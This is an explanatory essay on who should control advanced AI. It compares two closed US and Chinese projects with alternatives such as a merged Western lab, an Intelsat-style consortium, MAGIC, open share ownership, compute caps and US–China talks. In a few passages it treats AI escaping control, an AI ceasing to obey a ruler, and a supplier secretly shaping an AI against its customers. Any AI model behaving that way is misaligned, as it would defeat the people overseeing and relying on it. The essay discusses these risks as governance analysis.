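Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI. The cost of the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so Woodward and Rogoyski think nearly all other countries would fail if they tried to keep up. Those countries can realistically run models on their own computers, control their own data, negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with neighbours, and keep copies of open-weight models in case a supplier cuts them off.

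Two closed projects would leave other countries with only the older open models. If a country depended on one of the projects, the supplier could cut off its access, see what that country's ministries and hospitals asked the AI, and secretly design the version it sold them to serve the supplier's interests.

Governments are spending heavily to avoid depending on other countries for AI. UDN's *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制* cites a count by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of 184 state-backed AI projects in 67 countries and the European Union by mid-2026. These projects have not made the countries independent, because 92 percent of the language models they produced were trained on Nvidia chips. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, estimates that within five to ten years the EU could be spending about €1 trillion a year on AI, most of it with American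 cloud companies.

Countries without frontier developers have some leverage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes how they can influence developers through their markets and regulations. But that works only if the developer wants to sell to them, and a secret military project might not. Chipmaking machines, minerals, electricity and sites for data centres would be better bargaining tools, because the project would need them whether or not it had customers.

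With two projects, a third country could also play one against the other. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union later paid for much of it. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states" that deal with both powers without joining either. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can't individually match the United States or China, but can preserve real choices by working together.

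The superpowers are already making it harder for other countries to work with both. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that might serve Chinese companies, and added further requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. If the US and China each demanded exclusive loyalty in return for AGI, the world could split into two spheres of influence. Changing sides would then be risky, because a country's offices, factories and army would all run on its current partner's AI.

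Countries without AGI would be worse off under a single world monopoly than under a duopoly, since they would have nobody else to turn to. A duopoly would give them more room to bargain, though it would also expose them to a war between the two powers.

### Companies, voters and rivals

Leaving AGI with private companies would not spread power very widely either. Forethought expects a privately built AGI to follow either its chief executive or the company's shareholders, a small, unelected part of society. Abiri argues that the limits on military AI shouldn't depend on the courage of one chief executive. He describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. The public's principles overlapped with the company's own by only about half. He says Anthropic later wrote a new constitution for Claude that did not mention the experiment.

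An elected government at least has to face its voters. It also has ways of limiting power that companies lack, including courts that can rule against a minister. One court struck down most of the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic, but that case existed only because Anthropic was a separate company with the right to refuse and the money to sue. If the state ran the only project, nobody outside it could turn down a request for mass surveillance. Anthropic's refusal didn't achieve much, though. Abiri cites several accounts that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran after the ban, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove.

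Another Forethought essay, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, finds it very unclear whether merging the Western labs would be good overall. Its tentative guess is that a merger would be bad because it would raise the risk of concentrated power. This is consistent with Forethought's preference for a government-led project if AGI is likely to produce a world government, because that preference is about public versus private control rather than the number of projects. Several companies under strict public supervision would address the worries about private control and concentrated power better than either a merger or no supervision.

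Two rival state projects would check each other abroad, since neither government could safely try to conquer the world while the other also had AGI. The rivalry would do much less to protect people from their own rulers. Stalin carried out purges during the Cold War, and each government could use the other as an excuse for secrecy and emergency powers. Rivalry might still help a little, because a government with no rival would have less reason to care how it looked. In Brown v. Board of Education, the US Justice Department told the Supreme Court that school segregation was damaging the country's reputation abroad, and in 1954 the Court ruled segregation in public schools unconstitutional.

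### When would entrenched power last?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who thinks AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships", and it describes today's concentration of power in AI as almost impossible to reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a better standard by holding that concentrated power alone does not prove permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it should explain why each way of correcting it would fail.

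In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted the ways 303 authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008, leaving out those who died naturally or left under their regime's own rules.

| How the leader lost power | Share | Likely effect of an AGI monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 68% | Much harder once AI replaced the guards and generals |
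| Popular uprising | 11% | Harder if machines policed the streets |
| Public pressure to democratise | 10% | Weaker if the economy no longer needed workers |
| Assassination | 7% | Still possible, but a successor could take over the AI |
| Foreign intervention | 5% | Very hard unless another country had AGI |

Insiders removed two-thirds of these leaders, so replacing the people around a ruler with AI would matter more than replacing the workforce. A ruler who still needed human bodyguards and generals would be roughly as vulnerable to insiders as past dictators were, even with excellent surveillance.

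Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that a regime usually survives its dictator's death, but the successor may change course, as Khrushchev did after Stalin and Deng Xiaoping did after Mao. AI that enforced a dead ruler's instructions could prevent such changes. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI could also obstruct reform by enforcing every law perfectly. Some reforms began with people breaking a law, as black students did when they sat at segregated lunch counters in 1960, and a perfect police force could have stopped them at the door.

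Entrenched power would be close to permanent if AI had replaced the people who could refuse orders, no other state had AGI, and the ruler could pass control to a successor. If any of these conditions were missing, it could be reversed. All three would be missing early on, because people would still run the chip factories and power stations, and a rival could still steal the model's weights. Congress or a court would have its best chance to reverse it then, but would need to know what the project could do.

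The ruler might be less secure than they appeared. A ruler who had replaced every guard with AI would have nobody to call on if the AI stopped obeying.

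## What has been proposed instead of two closed national projects?

Some critics of a national AGI monopoly would instead keep several companies under strict supervision, others would share one project among many countries, and others would slow everyone down. Several of the proposed shared projects would themselves be monopolies, because their members would stop anyone else from building AGI.

### One Western project or several

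Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, who also worked on the study of AI-enabled coups, have compared a single Western AGI project with several. Their essay, which they call a rough research note, focuses on racing, theft and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson think this would help less than it seems to. Teams inside a merged project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also benefits safety, because companies look for flaws in each other's models, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

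The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips would speed up the American project, and a longer lead would let it slow down later, when caution mattered most. But bureaucracy might slow the project. China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or try to delay the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A president who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to order a pause.

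One project would give spies fewer systems to attack and could use the government's best security. But it would also be a more tempting target, and the attacks might start before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that a merger would do more to stop criminals and weaker states from stealing a model than to stop China, which has the means and would try harder.

They tentatively oppose a merger because they are most worried about power. Competing companies have the expertise to spot each other's misconduct and a motive to expose it. They also need customers, so they sell strong models widely. A single project would face neither pressure, and it would work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could.

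They also list ways they could be wrong. The government might be able to protect one project from spies but not five. Regulation might fail to stop companies from racing, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 has not yet faced a serious test. China might lack the chips to speed up much, which is plausible if American labs have about 16 times as much compute.

Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of how likely AI is to escape control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. If a merger would cut that risk by a quarter, someone who estimates it at 8 percent would expect it to fall by two percentage points, a benefit that a greater danger of dictatorship could easily outweigh. Someone who estimates it at 40 percent would expect it to fall by ten points and might reasonably accept the merger.

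Some people argue that a merger is inevitable because training costs keep rising and governments will want control for national security, so it would be better to design a good one early. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs may leave only a few projects rather than one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second project could pay for itself with half the revenue. They also argue that governments can get what they need from contractors.

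If there were several projects, the government could keep one from getting too far ahead by making the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. At the rates of algorithmic progress that MIRI estimated, a tenfold gap amounts to a lead of about seven to ten months. One drawback is that spies would have more places to steal strong weights from, because more companies would hold them.

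### Making a single project safer

Hadshar and Davidson suggest that if a government did merge the labs, the merged project might only pretrain models and test their safety. It would then have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. The public would get some of the benefits of a market, and the companies' engineers could notice problems with the models.

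The law could also bar the project from buying advertising, investing in the media or lobbying politicians, and require it to show outsiders what its models can do and how it judges their risks. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a more physical way to divide authority, in which several governments each hold part of a model's encrypted weights. One country could do the same with separate agencies, so that no single official could copy or run the model.

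Hadshar and Davidson admit that they have not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules. A company shares its models to avoid losing customers, but a monopoly would share them because of a policy, which officials could change. Split weights would be harder to get around than a duty to publish reports, because the project would need other people's cooperation to use the model. But a president who could dismiss the heads of all the agencies involved might still get every part.

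### A partnership of American allies

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies carry out the largest training runs together at heavily guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. The partnership would become a monopoly only near the end, so governments could learn from the pilot before committing themselves.

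Governments and companies would jointly own the partnership. Belfield describes it as led by the United States, so Washington would presumably have the largest say. Under a separate agreement, only countries whose AI rules an international agency had approved could import advanced chips. China could therefore qualify for chips without having any say in the project.

Allies would join because they need the chips and could not afford such a project alone. The United States would share the cost with them and gain legitimacy. In 2024, Belfield thought training a frontier model by 2030 might take 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did, along with tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power. Belfield acknowledges that the case for a joint project would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for compute. Judging by Anthropic's 2026 models, they seem to have done so.

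China would have little reason to welcome a partnership that treated it as an adversary until the last stage. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed its own AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. An allied project might therefore replace a race between two states with a race between two blocs.

### A project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a body for AGI similar to Intelsat, an organisation of governments that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat's members invested in it and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment. In the AGI project, the United States would run day-to-day operations and other countries would influence a small number of important decisions.

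The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four are essential to the supply of chips. So is Taiwan, but it could join only as an ordinary member under the name Chinese Taipei, presumably to avoid a dispute with Beijing.

| Who holds the shares | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
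| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries and to companies, which would get no votes | 23% |

The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all the other founders would together have 67 percent, just over the two-thirds needed. The United States could therefore block any major decision but could not pass one alone.

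Forethought openly wants its proposed project to have a monopoly, at least for a while, so that the project could pause for months during an intelligence recursion without anyone overtaking it. Members would promise not to train models with more than 10^27 operations unless the project approved. Non-members that kept to the same limit and did not attack members would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use the AI against their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

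China could buy shares, but even if it bought all 23 percent for sale, it would have about 24 percent of the votes, including its part of the reserved shares. That is too little to block a major decision. In return for its shares, it would have to give up independent frontier training. Beijing would be unlikely to accept this unless it had already fallen far behind, in which case it might stay in good standing for the sake of the benefits.

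The United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China or build a competitor, as European countries did by creating Airbus to compete with Boeing. Forethought concedes that these threats look unlikely now, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they expected AGI soon.

Two details of the plan are already out of date. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of the compute that would trigger the ban, so the project would have to lower its limit at once. The plan also puts half the project's data centres outside the United States, where every founder would have access to a switch that could shut them down, but in November 2026 President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting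 with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Intelsat also lost its monopoly, as the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival system, Intersputnik, and several countries launched their own satellites. Forethought still tentatively favours an international project, but says in its note that the case now looks weaker, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

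### MAGIC

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only AGI project in the world. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) sets out a version aimed at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Scientists from every member country would work in closed, guarded facilities. They would first study how to control powerful AI, and build it only once researchers and world leaders had strong evidence that they could do so safely.

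Everyone else would have to stay below a global cap on training compute. Miotti suggests 10^24 operations, roughly the amount used to train the original ChatGPT and a hundredth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Companies working close to the cap would have to prove in advance that their experiments were safe. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a system for halting training or withdrawing a model in an emergency, and officials would rehearse using it.

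MAGIC would belong to the governments that signed up, and they would have to decide whose votes counted. Giving the United States and China a veto each would let either country keep the research frozen forever, but without a veto, each would worry that the others might approve something it considered dangerous.

The cap would force the United States to shut down the work that gives it a lead. China would give up less, since its labs are behind, and would gain a place in the only project. Both would have to let inspectors into their data centres. Whichever stopped first would take the kind of risk that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would take over the Baruch Plan.

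Bostrom is sceptical of shared laboratories. He compares the idea with CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose staff have no dangerous secrets to protect. An AGI laboratory with employees from all over the world would be hard to secure. It also would not stop others from building AGI unless every capable country signed a binding ban, and there is very little sign that they would.

### Open global investment

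Bostrom proposes letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies that build AGI. He thinks property rights, which courts and investors already understand, might survive an intelligence recursion better than an institution created for the purpose. He also thinks this could start immediately, because many AI companies and their suppliers already sell shares.

Shares can carry different numbers of votes. In his example, anyone can buy class A shares, which carry one vote each. Only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI can own class B shares, which carry 10 votes, or class C shares, which carry 1,000. The company's founders might get class C shares. A thousand class C shares would carry as many votes as a million class A shares, so China could receive a large part of the profits and still have little control.

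Bostrom argues that this is fairer than an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates it at about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and only by them, and at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The difference is small. Someone in a poor country with no savings would own nothing either way, unless a government or charity bought shares on their behalf.

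The plan could include several companies, as now, or just one, the hypothetical AGI Corp. The United States could license only AGI Corp and press other countries to ban its competitors. AGI Corp would have many owners, but it would be as much of a monopoly as a state project.

Bostrom doesn't expect China to give up its own AGI work just because foreigners can own shares in an American AI company. A Chinese investor would still worry that Washington might stop the company from exporting its best AI. Bostrom still thinks a share of the profits and some say in the company's decisions might make rivals a little less desperate.

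Bostrom's proposal would work only if investors believed that the American government would not seize the company. To reassure them, he suggests treaties, public pledges and data centres in several countries. He also describes a system in which a group of countries hold cryptographic keys and the data centres run only while enough of those countries keep sending approval. Events since he wrote have made such assurances harder to believe. The Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and the Chinese government made Meta undo its purchase of Manus.

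### Limits on everyone

Governments could also agree to slow AI development without creating a joint project. Most such proposals limit the compute that anyone may use to train a model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how such an agreement between the NATO countries and China should end, because governments may refuse to sign if they can't see a way out.

Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when an agreement has achieved its purpose and should end. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that sets this out. Their exit terms mostly deal with countries that want to leave early.

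Every condition for lifting the limit has a weakness. A fixed end date is easy to check, but labs would spend the last months preparing to restart at full speed. A panel of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with its verdict. If the limit were to be lifted after a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause an accident.

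Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would write the conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any country could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because building a frontier data centre has taken about that long at the fastest, so the signatories would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

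A limit on compute would slow AI progress without stopping it, since researchers would keep improving their methods and data. Enforcement is the larger problem. Finke assumes that the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation, which might not deter a country that expected to become far more powerful than everyone else. A country might also face little penalty for leaving the agreement. The United States withdrew in 2002 from its 1972 treaty with Moscow on missile defences.

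The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would like AI development to slow down, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan that the United States could carry out alone. Congress would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and the government could block dangerous training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would favour the companies that helped write the rules.

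If Chinese labs did not pause too, two 90-day pauses would use up six months of an American lead of about seven months. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese labs save time by copying American models and would have less to copy. Even so, the plan would probably allow only a few pauses before it required an agreement with Beijing.

Forethought suggests that once AI passes certain thresholds, the United States should stop frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties on what should happen next. A month is very little time, since the talks on the Baruch Plan lasted half a year and failed. Forethought is also unsure how anyone would enforce the treaties.

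### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China resumed formal talks about AI in 2026, but they have not agreed to any limit on building it. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, said the dialogue must not drift towards global governance, so this administration would almost certainly reject a body like MAGIC.

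The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it quotes no joint commitment on AI.

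American officials described more than that. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent said that both leaders wanted a human involved in every decision to launch a major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such a rule could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it would not stop either country from seeking an AGI monopoly. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

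Bessent also said the competition over AI would not affect this agreement. That competition continues, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the summit. Trump said, "Whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins". The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan concluded in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The incident channel could still be valuable if it kept one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is a particular danger under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

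### Comparing the options

This table compares each option with two closed national projects. The entries are judgements, because no government has tried any of these designs for AI.

| Option | Racing | Risk of attack | Concentration of power | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several supervised Western companies | Continues at home and with China | Lower, unless one company gets far ahead | Lowest of the options that build AGI | High; close to the present |
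| One Western project with safeguards | Ends at home, may worsen with China | Little different | High if officials ignore the safeguards | Needs a new law and a lot of money |
| US-led allied partnership | Falls among allies, continues with China | Still high while China is outside | Shared among allies, with Washington leading | A pilot is possible |
| Intelsat-style project | Falls among members, may continue with China | Somewhat lower if outsiders trust the promised benefits | Allies can block major decisions only | Needs a treaty and American consent to foreign kill switches |
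| MAGIC | Ends if everyone obeys | Low among members, high for a country that refuses | One body controls all AGI work | Very low |
| Open investment | Slightly less with China; ends at home only if there is one company | Slightly lower if rivals own shares | Shareholders and the host government share control | High for several companies, but foreign investors must trust the host |
| International cap or pause | Slows, but may restart when the agreement ends | Low if inspections work | No project gains a monopoly | Low without trust between Washington and Beijing |
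| American pacing law | Slows in the United States only | Somewhat lower | Government can block training, but several labs remain | Moderate; Congress could pass it alone |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Unchanged | Slightly lower | Unchanged | Already under way |
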